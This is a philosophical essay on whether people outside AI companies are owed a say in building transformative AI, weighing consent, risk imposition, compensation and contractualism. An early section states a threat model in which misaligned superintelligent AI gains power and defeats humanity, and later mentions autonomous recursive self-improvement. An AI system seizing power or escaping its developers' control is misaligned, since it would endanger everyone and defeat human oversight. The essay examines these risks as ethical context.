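# Should people who are not building transformative AI have a say in whether it is built?

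## Who the non-participants are and what standing could mean

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A handful of companies are trying to build it, and some want to go further and build superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Both the people who run these companies and their harshest critics say the attempt could end in disaster for everyone. Most people are non-participants, meaning that the decision whether to build transformative AI affects them but they have no part in making it. The question of what they are owed is about standing, a person's claim on how others reach a decision.

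In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) approaches the question by imagining a passenger in a taxi with two close family members. A bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, with a 1% probability of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström assumes that any sane passenger would refuse. He then turns to Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to release GPT-5.

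Häggström sees three differences between the two cases. The passenger knows the probability of a crash, while nobody has a reliable figure for the risk of releasing a new AI model. The stakes are far larger with GPT-5, which might do much more good than saving five minutes but might also endanger eight billion people rather than four. And the driver asked for permission, while Altman had asked almost none of the people whose lives might be at risk. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. That is plausible for the missing estimate and the missing permission, but less obvious for the stakes, because the possible benefits are larger along with the possible harm.

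OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and no catastrophe followed. That does little to settle whether Altman should have asked first, just as a driver who jumps the bridge and lands safely has still gambled with his passengers' lives.

### What is at stake on each side

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to extinction risk from AI, now compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026). Refusing the operation is also dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might speed up medicine enough to cure their diseases and even reverse ageing. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, attacks Bostrom's conclusions but accepts this premise, and calls the prospects for radical life extension excellent if the superintelligence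 has goals compatible with ours.

The fear of catastrophe comes from that proviso. Häggström argues that human intelligence is unlikely to be the upper limit, so machines could become much better than people at whatever it takes to gain power. He adds that developers cannot yet ensure such machines would have the intended goals, and that if the goals differ, humans could lose the resulting conflict.

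AI developers acknowledge that the technology could bring both large benefits and serious harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also lists the risks of losing control of AI systems, of their use in bioterrorism and of serious economic disruption. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has said that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI can offer. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026), Mackenzie Austin quotes this remark and objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

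The usual tool for weighing a gamble of this kind is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Take one passenger in the taxi who has 40 years left to live. Jumping the bridge offers a 99% chance of gaining five minutes and a 1% chance of losing 40 years:

0.99 × (+5 minutes) + 0.01 × (−40 years) ≈ −0.4 years, or about −146 days

The 146 days is the average loss per passenger over a great many such jumps, and no passenger would lose exactly that. Whether jumping is worthwhile also depends on the purpose of the trip. If one passenger were bleeding and getting there five minutes sooner might save his life, the calculation could favour jumping, which is Bostrom's point about surgery.

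Häggström calculates that if GPT-5 had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000. He takes that number seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive. It leaves out any benefits, and decision theorists disagree about whether to trust calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The number is also the same whether the people at risk agreed to the risk or had no say, which limits its use in deciding who should have standing.

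### Who has no part in the decision

The few participants are the executives and directors of the leading companies and the officials who could stop those companies. Even most of the companies' own staff have little power over the pace of development. Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, report that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on Washington to back an international slowdown, which they would not need to do if they could order one themselves.

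Users of AI have a little leverage because companies want their money and attention, but cancelling a subscription doesn't lower their risk from a catastrophe. Non-users don't have even that leverage, and they too are affected whether AI development succeeds or fails. Häggström expects that even if AI works as its developers hope, it would disrupt every sector of the labour market, including the jobs of people who have never used a chatbot.

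Citizens of countries without AI companies have even less say. An American can at least vote for legislators with authority over OpenAI, while a Kenyan cannot. In September 2026, President Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. James Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, describes the governments of the Global South as watching from the sidelines. Their citizens may also gain less from AI, since, as Bostrom notes, the country that leads in AI might benefit more than others.

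Children cannot vote, and the adults who normally speak for them may have a conflict of interest on this subject. By Bostrom's reasoning, people who are old or gravely ill have the most to gain from an early launch of superintelligence, because they may not live to see a late one. Young and healthy people have less to lose by waiting until it is safer. A sick parent who speaks for a healthy child therefore has personal reasons to prefer an earlier launch than is best for the child.

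People not yet born cannot speak for themselves, and the decision may determine whether they ever exist. Bostrom's 2026 analysis considers only people alive today, though his earlier work counted future people too. Häggström cites one of Bostrom's older estimates, that 10<sup>16</sup> future humans could live on this planet, more than a million times the present population. If those lives are given full weight, they outweigh everything else in the calculation. Häggström now regards them as an impractical detour, because a threat to everyone alive is reason enough to act.

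### Four grades of standing

Non-participants could have any of four claims on the people who decide:

- **Being counted:** the decision-makers must weigh what the decision would do to them.
- **Being heard:** the decision-makers must also let them speak, and must consider what they say.
- **Voting:** the group decides together, and the result binds the decision-makers along with everyone who voted the other way.
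- **Vetoing:** any one person can stop the plan by refusing.

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the grade of standing. Suppose a company has trained a new system that will affect 100 people, 60 of them customers. Releasing it now, rather than after three more months of testing, is worth $150 to each customer and nothing to the other 40 people. Early release carries a 1% chance of a failure that would cost each of the 100 people $10,000, an expected loss of $100 per person. The extra testing would remove that risk.

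If nobody outside has standing, the company considers only its own revenue and releases the system. If it must count everyone's gains and losses, it waits, because the 60 customers gain a net $50 each, or $3,000 in total, while the other 40 people lose $100 each, or $4,000. If it must hear people, it may learn something missing from its figures. A nurse among the 40 might explain that the local clinic runs on old software that the new system could easily break into. The company might then switch off that ability, or it might listen and change nothing. If all 100 people vote for their own gain, release wins 60 to 40, even though total losses exceed total gains. If each person has a veto, any one of the 40 can block the release. A veto for everyone in the world would block almost any large project.

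So a higher grade does not always lead to a more cautious result. In this example, counting protects the minority better than voting does, provided the company calculates honestly and knows what to include.

The second condition often fails. Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation to the US housing department, collected cases from federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods. In one from Denver, described in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), planners noticed that local shopkeepers overcharged residents and concluded that the residents needed consumer education. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The two sides agreed to drop the classes and set up credit institutions instead. The planners had considered the residents' welfare from the start, but they misjudged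 what the residents needed until they asked them.

But Arnstein was scornful of consultation on its own, because the people in charge can ignore what they hear. Her ladder has eight rungs, from manipulation up to citizen control, and she classed informing, consulting and placating people as tokenism. Even a vote can give people no real influence. At a meeting in New Haven, officials who had already drawn up the plan asked residents to vote on whether they favoured a health clinic. One observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood.

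Aviv Ovadya, Kyle Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, apply a similar scale to AI companies and their regulators. At the lowest level, a public process only informs the company. At the next, the public writes a decision that takes effect unless the company overrides it by a procedure fixed beforehand, which gives the public a role somewhere between being heard and voting. At the level above that, the decision is binding. The two highest levels address the weakness that the New Haven meeting exposed. At the lower of these, the company commits in advance to hold a binding process whenever a certain condition arises. At the highest, it also gives up control over when and how such processes take place.

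### Interests and preferences

Anyone counting non-participants has to decide whether to count their interests, meaning what is good for them, or their preferences, meaning what they want. Bostrom's calculations concern interests, chiefly the length and quality of life, and he warns that stated preferences may differ from them. An old woman might gain from an early launch but still want a later one for her grandchild's sake. People may also care about future generations, misjudge the danger or give the answer that sounds respectable.

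They may not know what they can ask for, either. Arnstein describes survey after survey in which poor mothers said they most wanted a small playground. Most of them answered without knowing their options, and she suggests they might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known free health insurance was possible. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) raises a problem specific to AI: people's wants form through interaction, so a widely used system can alter the preferences it is supposed to satisfy.

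These are reasons to interpret preferences carefully, but they may not justify overriding them. Häggström guesses, without survey evidence, that if the average person were offered a life of 1,000 years in exchange for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, they would most likely reply with an expletive. If he is right, a planner who accepts the gamble on everyone's behalf, for their own good, is practising paternalism on a very large scale. The grades of standing differ here because a planner can count people's interests without consulting them, while a vote records what they want, whether or not it is wise.

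### Which decision?

"Whether to build AI" covers at least four separate decisions, and a person could have a vote in one but no say in the others.

Non-participants could first have a say when a company decides whether to train a new model. Anthropic recently delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, according to Michael Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. At this stage, non-participants would be judging a forecast, since nobody knows exactly what a model can do before it exists. Waiting until the model is finished carries a different risk. Häggström points out that staff must use a model to test it, so some of the danger comes before any release.

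The taxi story represents the decision to release a model, but the taxi jumps only once, while companies keep releasing models. Suppose the public accepted a 2% risk of extinction from GPT-5, and then the same risk from each later model by any company. After 35 releases, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.98<sup>35</sup>, or about 49%. Häggström uses this kind of calculation to warn against setting an acceptable level of risk one model at a time.

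A company can also let a model help build its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the limit of this, recursive self-improvement, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. This work happens inside the company, so a public vote on releases would not affect it. In November 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. He proposes 60 to 90 days for a future law. Häggström had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he judged that the promise amounted to slowing to 85.

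All of these follow from the decision to pursue superintelligence at all. In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal (2024) complain that public debate skips this decision. Their subject is artificial general intelligence, a system at least as good as the median human at any cognitive task. They consider safeguards necessary but far from enough, and want democracies to decide whether to build such a system as well. They cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back. They also doubt that companies give the public much influence by inviting its input, since the companies still control the agenda.

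In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, so it is a mistake to ask only whether the benefits justify some fixed risk. He considers a halt both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build transformative AI first. If he is right about feasibility, the public should want a say over methods and pace, though on Lazar and Pascal's view that would exclude it from the most important decision, whether to build transformative AI at all.

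## Moral argument: is it wrong to expose people to a risk they have not accepted?

Killing people without their consent violates their rights, so risking their lives without their consent seems to violate their rights too. Suppose a man points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. He has wronged her even if the gun doesn't fire and she never finds out. By the same reasoning, an AI company wrongs everyone on Earth if it risks killing them without their permission, whether or not anyone dies.

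Philosophers use the term risk imposition for exposing another person to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. The argument that this is wrong without consent appeals to critics of AI companies because they can make it without estimating how AI might benefit people. Häggström finds it plausible at first glance that Altman would act immorally by risking other people's lives without their informed consent, meaning permission given freely by people who understand the proposal and can refuse it. But he doesn't rely on this argument, because it would also condemn many things that nearly everyone accepts.

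### The paralysis problem

Drivers impose a small risk of death on the pedestrians they pass, airlines on the people under their flight paths, and anyone who lights a gas stove in a block of flats on the neighbours. None of them asks those people for consent. If everyone had an absolute right against such risks, hardly any ordinary activity would be permissible, a difficulty known as the paralysis problem.

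Letting people waive the right doesn't help much. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) imagines a town where imposing a risk requires everyone's actual consent. One resident vetoes another's driving, and the driver vetoes the first resident's coal fire because the smoke is bad for his lungs. Everyone blocks everyone else, creating what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates".

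A natural fix is to say that a risk violates someone's rights only if it is large enough. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), could not find a principled place to set that cutoff. His doubt carries some weight, because his political theory rests on strong individual rights. He tried measuring a risk by its expected harm, but on the traditional view of rights, stealing even a penny violates them, so a harm can be very small and still be a violation.

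Suppose a regulator values a life at $10 million. A one-in-a-billion risk of death is then equivalent to a loss of one cent. If stealing a cent violates a right, so does imposing that risk, and the woman driving to the shops would again be violating other people's rights. If only losses of $11 or more counted as violations, she could impose a one-in-a-million risk, but a thief could also take $10 without violating anyone's rights.

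Suppose an AI company accepts a 2% chance of killing everyone. The figure comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who, as Häggström recounts, proposed in 2023 that people state their "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept from continued AI development, and gave his own as 2%. For each person alive, that is 20,000 times the risk of the one-in-a-million drive, or $200,000 on the regulator's scale. Nobody defends a cutoff near that for cars or stoves. So the difficulty of drawing a line casts doubt on an absolute right against risk, but it does little to justify a company in accepting a 2% risk. It would matter more if the chance of catastrophe were tiny.

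A cutoff ignores benefits, though, and AI might do far more good than a trip to the shops.

### Prohibition or compensation

Nozick sees three ways to treat a risky act. Society could ban it and punish anyone who does it, even if no harm results. It could allow the act provided the risk-taker compensates anyone who is harmed. Or it could require the risk-taker to compensate everyone exposed to the risk, including those who are not harmed.

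Paying the victims afterwards is the most convenient of these, but he has several objections to relying on it. One is that it leaves fear uncompensated. A man who hears that someone slipped, broke an arm and won $2,000 in court may think the victim lucky. But if a stranger says he may break the man's arm next month, and promises to pay him $2,000 if he does, the man will spend the month in fear. People who worry all month but are never attacked get nothing. Another objection is that the risk-taker pays only enough to make up for the loss, whereas a person with a chance to refuse could have bargained for a share of the gain. And if no sum could make up for an injury, allowing it only on condition of compensation amounts to banning it.

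Death is the hardest harm to compensate. Nozick suggests paying the estates of people killed by the risky activity. Each person could benefit while alive by selling the right to that payment to a firm that buys many such rights.

This arrangement would not work after extinction, because no estates, firms or courts would remain, so the AI company would have to compensate people in advance. At $200,000 each for eight billion people, the bill would be $1.6 quadrillion, more than ten times what the world economy produces in a year. Even that assumes people would accept a 2% chance of death at the same rate as a one-in-a-million chance, which they probably wouldn't. The company might answer that cures and wealth would compensate people, but on Nozick's view, the best way to find out whether a price is acceptable is to negotiate it with the people concerned.

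He allows some acts without prior consent, when asking would be impossible or very costly and the benefits are great. He excludes acts that people fear even when they expect compensation, and a 2% chance that everyone dies is surely one of those. But fear is a weak basis for the exclusion, because people who have never heard of the risk don't fear it, and it would be odd if a company could make the act permissible by not telling them.

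If the public stopped the company, it might owe the company compensation. Nozick thinks that people who ban a risky activity for their own safety must sometimes compensate those they restrict. An epileptic who is forbidden to drive is owed compensation, because he loses something that almost everyone else has and might have driven all his life without hurting anyone. A manufacturer's neighbours, however, may stop him from using an efficient but dangerous process without compensating him, provided he can still earn a living in safer ways. An AI company that could go on selling its existing models looks much more like the manufacturer.

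Nozick's approach has more trouble when many companies each take a small risk. He observes that a single act may be too safe to worry anyone, while many such acts together pose a serious danger. Banning them all would be too strict, so somebody has to choose which to allow, as societies did when they accepted mines and railways. He admits that where individuals have rights but there is no government, no institution is entitled to make that choice. This counts against leaving AI risk to private bargains between companies and the people they endanger.

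### A right that can give way

David McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, holds that people have a right that others not expose them to any risk of harm, however small. He denies that rights are absolute, so this right does not forbid every action that carries some risk. Suppose a man will die unless he takes a little of a drug that belongs to his neighbour, who has plenty and is away on holiday. He may take it, but the drug is still hers, which explains why he must compensate her. If she needed it to save her own life, it would be wrong for him to take it. Following the philosopher Judith Thomson, McCarthy concludes that a person may infringe a right if the good that results sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right's holder.

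McCarthy too measures the burden of a risk by its expected harm, so a 10% chance of a harm of ten units is as great a burden as a certain harm of one unit. The greater the burden, the more good it takes to justify it. A drive in the country takes very little to justify, while speeding takes something like the need to get a critically injured passenger to hospital. In normal circumstances, he thinks, no amount of good could justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without their consent.

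McCarthy defends a right against even tiny risks with the case of a man who wants to save money on disposing of a poisonous chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour bears a one-in-100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each bear a one-in-a-million risk. Using the river would kill one person on average, 100,000 times the expected toll of using the pond. Yet if people had a right only against high risks, he might be allowed to use the river but not the pond. McCarthy admits that philosophers have no clear theory of how to add up the rights of many people. Still, his example suggests that even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would need serious justification, because it falls on billions of people.

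A 2% chance of death for each of eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths. The good would have to be greater than that burden, and McCarthy suggests probably much greater. He offers no formula for comparing the two and admits that the judgment relies heavily on intuition. His theory therefore doesn't rule out the gamble from the start. A company that expected to cure most diseases would at least have an argument, and the dispute would then be about the size of the benefits, which the simple appeal to consent had seemed to make irrelevant.

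McCarthy thinks a person should normally seek consent before infringing a right, even when the good is great enough to justify going ahead without it. The exception is when asking would be too onerous, for instance because nobody knows who will bear the risk or because it falls on a huge number of people. An AI company knows who will bear the risk, since it falls on everyone. The company could object that this is too many people to ask, but how much effort it should make surely depends on the stakes. Asking a whole town is too much to expect of a driver going out to buy milk, but a company that spends billions of dollars on computing could afford to ask a great many people. McCarthy's right therefore gives non-participants a claim to be heard, and a veto if the good isn't great enough to justify the infringement.

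McCarthy's article also weakens the comparison with Russian roulette. In one example, a Sunday drive imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on a man named Jones, who lives by the road. In another, someone plays roulette on Jones for fun, with one bullet in a gun that has a million chambers. The odds and the pleasure are the same, but many people would condemn only the game. McCarthy suspects that they are reacting to the player's intentions. AI developers resemble the driver, since they foresee a possible catastrophe but don't aim at one, so the case against them has to rest on the size of the risk.

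McCarthy judges a risky act by its expected consequences, as in the opening argument, though he concedes that there is much to say for judging it by what actually happens. Hansson objects more strongly to judging by results. He describes an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing under a heavy transport. If the bridge holds, anyone who judges only by results must say that she did the right thing. Judging by results also gives no guidance to an engineer, or an AI company, that has yet to decide.

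### A fair exchange of risks

McCarthy lets a benefit to one person justify a risk to another, but Hansson is wary of this. He presumes that nobody may expose others to risk, then looks for conditions that override that presumption. Requiring only that total benefits be greater would let a factory endanger its neighbours' health for the profit of the rest of Sweden. But if every risk had to benefit the person who bears it, a pedestrian could object to each passing car, since a stranger's trip does nothing for her.

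Hansson's solution is to look at whole practices instead of single acts. The pedestrian gains from a system in which everyone, including her, may drive. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. For example, a woman may live beside a factory whose product she never buys, while someone else lives beside a factory that makes something she does buy.

This still leaves room for exploitation. Hansson imagines a society in which an upper class lives in safety and a lower class does all the dangerous work, in return for lives only slightly better than they would have outside society. Everyone benefits, but unequally, so he also requires fairness. He ends with a rule that permits exposing a person to a risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits her. He calls this a preliminary proposal.

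The AI company satisfies this rule better than the factory in one respect, since its chief executive would die along with everyone else. But the risk isn't reciprocal as it is in driving, because a farmer in Kenya bears it and has no comparable risk to impose in return. The company would have to show that she comes out ahead anyway, through better medicine or a higher income, and that her share of the benefits is fair compared with the shareholders'. A binding promise of cheap medicine for everyone would support its case more than a forecast of enormous total benefits. Hansson also asks for reasons that justify exposing each particular person, and the reasons that work for an 80-year-old with heart disease may not work for a healthy child.

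The risk of extinction is also harder to justify as part of an exchange. Traffic accidents kill a few people while the system goes on benefiting the rest. Charles Fried made a similar proposal, suggesting that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death. Nozick pointed out that children who die from such risks never receive the benefits that adults get from imposing them. If AI caused extinction soon after launch, nobody would receive the benefits that were supposed to justify the risk.

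Hansson's rule doesn't require anyone's permission, which is its main gap on the question of standing. A company that sincerely believed its plan was fair could go ahead without asking, and companies are poor judges of whether their own plans are fair. They may also be wrong about the odds. Hansson points out that for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are mistaken may be the largest part of the risk. The 2% figure could be such a mistake, since Häggström puts the present danger in double digits. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

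### Why medical consent does not carry over

Doctors can settle whether a risk is acceptable more simply, by asking the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how this practice came to dominate medicine during the 20th century, replacing an older trust that the doctor knows best. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on people, called the voluntary consent of research subjects "absolutely essential". The idea later spread to engineering. Lotte Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, asks how comparable medicine and engineering are, given that informed consent was originally meant to protect a patient's autonomy.

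The comparison with surgery breaks down because a patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else from having one, whereas nobody can decline superintelligence while others accept it. One person's refusal must therefore either stop the project for everybody or fail to stop it. If it stops the project, any one of eight billion people can veto it, and Häggström warns that such a rule would halt the technological progress that has created so much wealth. If it doesn't, people have no way to opt out, and he reports Hansson's view that the term "informed consent" would then be inappropriate.

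One could try to avoid this universal veto problem by giving people influence in proportion to what they stand to lose. A homeowner might then have a veto over a road through her house, but not over one across a field she never uses. This could work for roads and factories, where some people stand to lose much more than others. But a risk of extinction puts everyone's life at stake, so either everyone gets a veto or the most that anyone can claim is a share in a joint decision.

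Medical consent also comes late in the process, when a patient says yes or no to a treatment that a doctor has already chosen. Members of the public might prefer something that no company has offered, such as AI for medical research without a general superintelligence, and they couldn't ask for it by answering a yes-or-no question.

Häggström thinks that perhaps the closest analogy in the literature is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter climate change, for example by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Pak-Hang Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016) explains three difficulties in asking everyone's permission for this, all of which also apply to superintelligence. Nobody could opt out of the altered climate. Its effects would reach people not yet born, who cannot consent. And it is unclear how anyone could give informed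 permission when the scientists themselves are deeply uncertain.

Some critics conclude that spraying would be inherently undemocratic. Wong thinks this conclusion is too hasty, because explicit permission is only one kind of consent. Officials could instead infer consent from the risks that people accept elsewhere, or ask what people would accept under suitable conditions, an idea related to contractualism. He has doubts about both approaches. Inferring consent requires an objective scale for comparing risks, and gives the decision to whoever claims to know that scale. An AI company would also struggle to name a technology that the public has knowingly accepted at a 2% risk of extinction. Wong's objection to the second approach is that people have not actually agreed, and they may differ too deeply about what makes a good life for any one set of conditions to suit them all.

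According to Wong, the kind of consent people favour depends on the kind of democracy they believe in. Those who think a decision is legitimate only if the people subject to it take part will want explicit permission, while those content with elected representatives may ask only for institutions that everyone has reason to accept. He cites Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, who in 2009 wanted informed consent for geoengineering research. By 2013 they had dropped it in favour of decisions by legitimate political institutions that represent all affected people and respect their rights. AI has no such institution. Company boards answer mainly to investors, and even the US government represents only about 4% of the people at risk.

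Häggström also gives up on individual informed consent for projects of this size, but he denies that companies may therefore proceed without permission. He wants collective consent, which a group gives through an accepted procedure, such as a majority vote, and which binds those who disagree. He thinks this would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who are well informed about it, and in August 2025 he saw neither. He would want this consent even if AI killed nobody, because a successful project would still transform all of society. The outvoted minority would still face a risk they had refused, so collective consent needs its own justification.

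### The cost of inaction

Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, object that turning down the company's gamble needs justifying too, because it also has results. People die every day of diseases that superintelligence might cure, and consequentialists see no moral difference between causing a death and allowing one. Aaronson defends his 2% in a similar way, arguing that humanity faces many other threats to its survival and that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth the risk.

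Suppose an epidemic will kill 300 of the 10,000 people in a town. The council can add an untested medicine to the water supply. The medicine has a 98% chance of curing everyone and a 2% chance of killing everyone. On average, 200 people die if the council uses it and 300 if it doesn't. A consequentialist who looks only at deaths in the town would use the medicine, and would accuse a reluctant council of sacrificing 100 lives, on average, to avoid the risk of killing people itself.

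The traditional reply is that the disease would kill the 300, whereas the council itself would kill the 10,000 if the medicine failed. Most people draw this kind of distinction when they think a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient for her organs, even to save five others. A consequentialist may doubt that intuitions about surgeons are a good guide to public policy. The distinction is also less clear when a government bans AI development, because the government is then blocking a rescue that somebody else is attempting. Still, police who stop an ambulance from cutting across a crowded playground are preventing a rescue that endangers people who never agreed to the risk, and they have not killed the patient inside.

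A rights theorist can still give weight to the 300. McCarthy considers the good that comes of infringing a right and allows that preventing harm may count for more than other goods, so he can take deaths from delay into account. But he would want more than a slightly better average outcome. Saving 300 people might not be enough for him if 200 others were expected to die as a result, while saving 5,000 might be. Much of his disagreement with the consequentialist is therefore about how large the margin must be.

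Hansson objects to adding up the deaths, because the gains and losses belong to different people. In his example, a chemical plant has a gas leak that only one repairman can fix. Sending him in would give him a 90% chance of dying. Releasing the gas would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-1,000 chance of dying, for ten expected deaths. Hansson argues that a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to him. Critics of AI companies should use this example carefully, since sparing the repairman means imposing a risk on thousands of people who have not consented either.

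In the town example, the strength of Hansson's objection depends on who is likely to fall ill. If everyone is equally vulnerable, the medicine lowers each person's risk of death from 3% to 2%, and nobody is put at greater risk for someone else's benefit. If the epidemic kills only old people, the medicine raises young people's risk from zero to 2% for the benefit of others. Superintelligence falls somewhere between these two cases, because almost everyone might eventually gain from it, but the old and the sick have the most to gain from building it sooner.

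Hansson also questions whether expected values should decide a case like this. Minimising expected deaths makes sense for seat belts because there are so many road accidents that a rule that lowers the expected number of deaths will almost certainly lower the actual number. A gamble on everyone's life can't average out in this way, because after one loss there is no one left to gamble again. That doesn't prove the gamble wrong, but it removes the most common reason for using expected values to decide.

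Consent still matters if everyone in the town is equally vulnerable and the medicine improves everyone's odds. A doctor may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if surgery would clearly improve her chances. If one patient can refuse a risk that is in her favor, it is hard to see why a company may impose such a risk on millions of people who don't want it. The consequentialist's best answer is that the patient's refusal shortens only her own life, while a refusal that stopped superintelligence would also lead to the deaths of people who wanted to take the chance. No company can build superintelligence only for the people who want it, so one group will have to live with the other's choice.

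## Moral argument: what might replace consent that cannot be collected

Nobody can collect the individual consent of eight billion people, and some would certainly refuse. A company that wants to build superintelligence anyway might claim to have a substitute nearly as good as consent. It could say that people have shown their agreement by using its products, that it will compensate them for any losses, that everyone would agree if they considered the matter fairly, or that it is acting for people's benefit in an emergency.

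### Consent by use

ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch, and they all signed up voluntarily. They liked it and kept using it, and many now pay for it. People judged cars and mobile phones in much the same way, by choosing whether to buy them, so a referendum on AI might seem unnecessary when customers have already chosen. The companies are also open about their aims. A subscriber can easily find out that OpenAI wants to build superintelligence, and the subscription helps pay for the attempt.

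Critics reply that many users don't know what they are supposed to have accepted. Someone who asks a chatbot for a shopping list may never have heard that its makers see a risk of human extinction from AI. Other users are under pressure. A translator whose competitors use AI to work twice as fast must use it too or lose her clients, so her subscription is weak evidence that she is glad AI exists. Similarly, many people joined social media because everyone else had.

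A defender could answer that these complaints apply to almost anything people buy. Few drivers understand their engines or know the accident statistics, and many drive only because their town has no buses, yet they still consented to buy their cars. That seems right, but consent to a purchase covers only the product. Someone can be grateful for software that translates languages or predicts the shapes of proteins without wanting a machine that outdoes people at everything. Helping to pay for the larger project doesn't change this, just as a household whose electricity bill helps finance a new reactor hasn't agreed to live next door to it.

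Most of the world's people don't use chatbots, so they haven't consented even under the most generous definition of consent. If using a chatbot counts as consent, avoiding one ought to count as refusal, yet people who infer consent from sales figures rarely count those who stayed away. In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres complains more bluntly that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted chatbots.

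The columnist Steven Boykey Sidley, in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*, doubts that a market can settle the matter even among customers. He thinks letting people decide whether a product is worth its price works tolerably well when harms are easy to measure, because a government can then ban poisons or unsafe workplaces. But if a chatbot gradually changes what millions of people believe, nobody can trace the change to its source. Sidley would rather hold a public vote on AI, though he admits he has no idea what the question on the ballot should be.

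### Compensation

Economists have tests for approving a change that some people have not agreed to. A change passes the Pareto test, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Few large changes pass. The Kaldor–Hicks test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks developed in 1939, requires only that the winners gain enough that they could fully compensate the losers and still be better off.

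Suppose a new AI system raises the incomes of 90 workers by $2,000 a year each and costs 10 others $15,000 a year each. The winners gain $180,000 a year in total and the losers lose $150,000. The system fails the Pareto test but passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, because the winners could pay the losers $150,000 and keep $30,000. If they did pay, the change would also pass the Pareto test.

The Kaldor–Hicks test doesn't require the winners to pay, however, and the ten workers may take little comfort in knowing that they could have been compensated. The usual defence is that a government will apply the test to hundreds of projects, and people who lose from one will gain from others. That may be good enough for roads and trade rules, but it doesn't work for a project that causes extinction, because there would be no later projects for the losers to gain from.

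Death is a problem for both tests because they assume that some payment would restore what the loser has lost. By Nozick's definition, a payment fully compensates someone only if it leaves her no worse off than if the act had never happened. Money can do that for lost wages, but she can't receive anything if she is dead, and a payment to her family makes up for their loss, not hers. People do accept higher pay for slightly more dangerous work, but they accept only a small chance of death and expect to survive.

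Someone who imposes a risk can pay before the harm or after it, and Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, shows how much the timing matters. Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, lives under a flight path, where each resident has a one-in-a-million chance of being hit by debris from a plane. One day a falling part costs him his left arm. Suppose that $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. The airlines could promise that sum to anyone who is hit, or they could give every resident 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards. The expected value of the two schemes is the same:

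1/1,000,000 × $500,000 = $0.50

Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that he has already received his 50 cents. One reply is that people would still owe Jeb the ordinary help they owe anyone they find injured. Endörfer answers that if this help ends when Jeb reaches the hospital, it leaves him far worse off than he needs to be, since a larger payment would cost each contributor very little.

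Companies could pay for many of the harms that AI might cause after they happen, for example by compensating a clinic after a cyberattack or supporting workers who lose their jobs. A law requiring this would give companies a reason to be careful. For extinction, only the 50-cent scheme is available. It would be no fairer than the airlines' version, even though nobody would be left to complain.

### What nobody could reasonably reject

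The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a test that relies on neither actual consent nor payment. He argues that an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. The theory is called contractualism because it concerns the terms on which people could agree to live together. The agreement is hypothetical. Endörfer explains that contractualists consider the reasons that anyone in a given position would normally have, such as wanting to keep their limbs, rather than consulting actual people. A company could therefore apply the test without asking anyone, which makes it an attractive substitute for consent.

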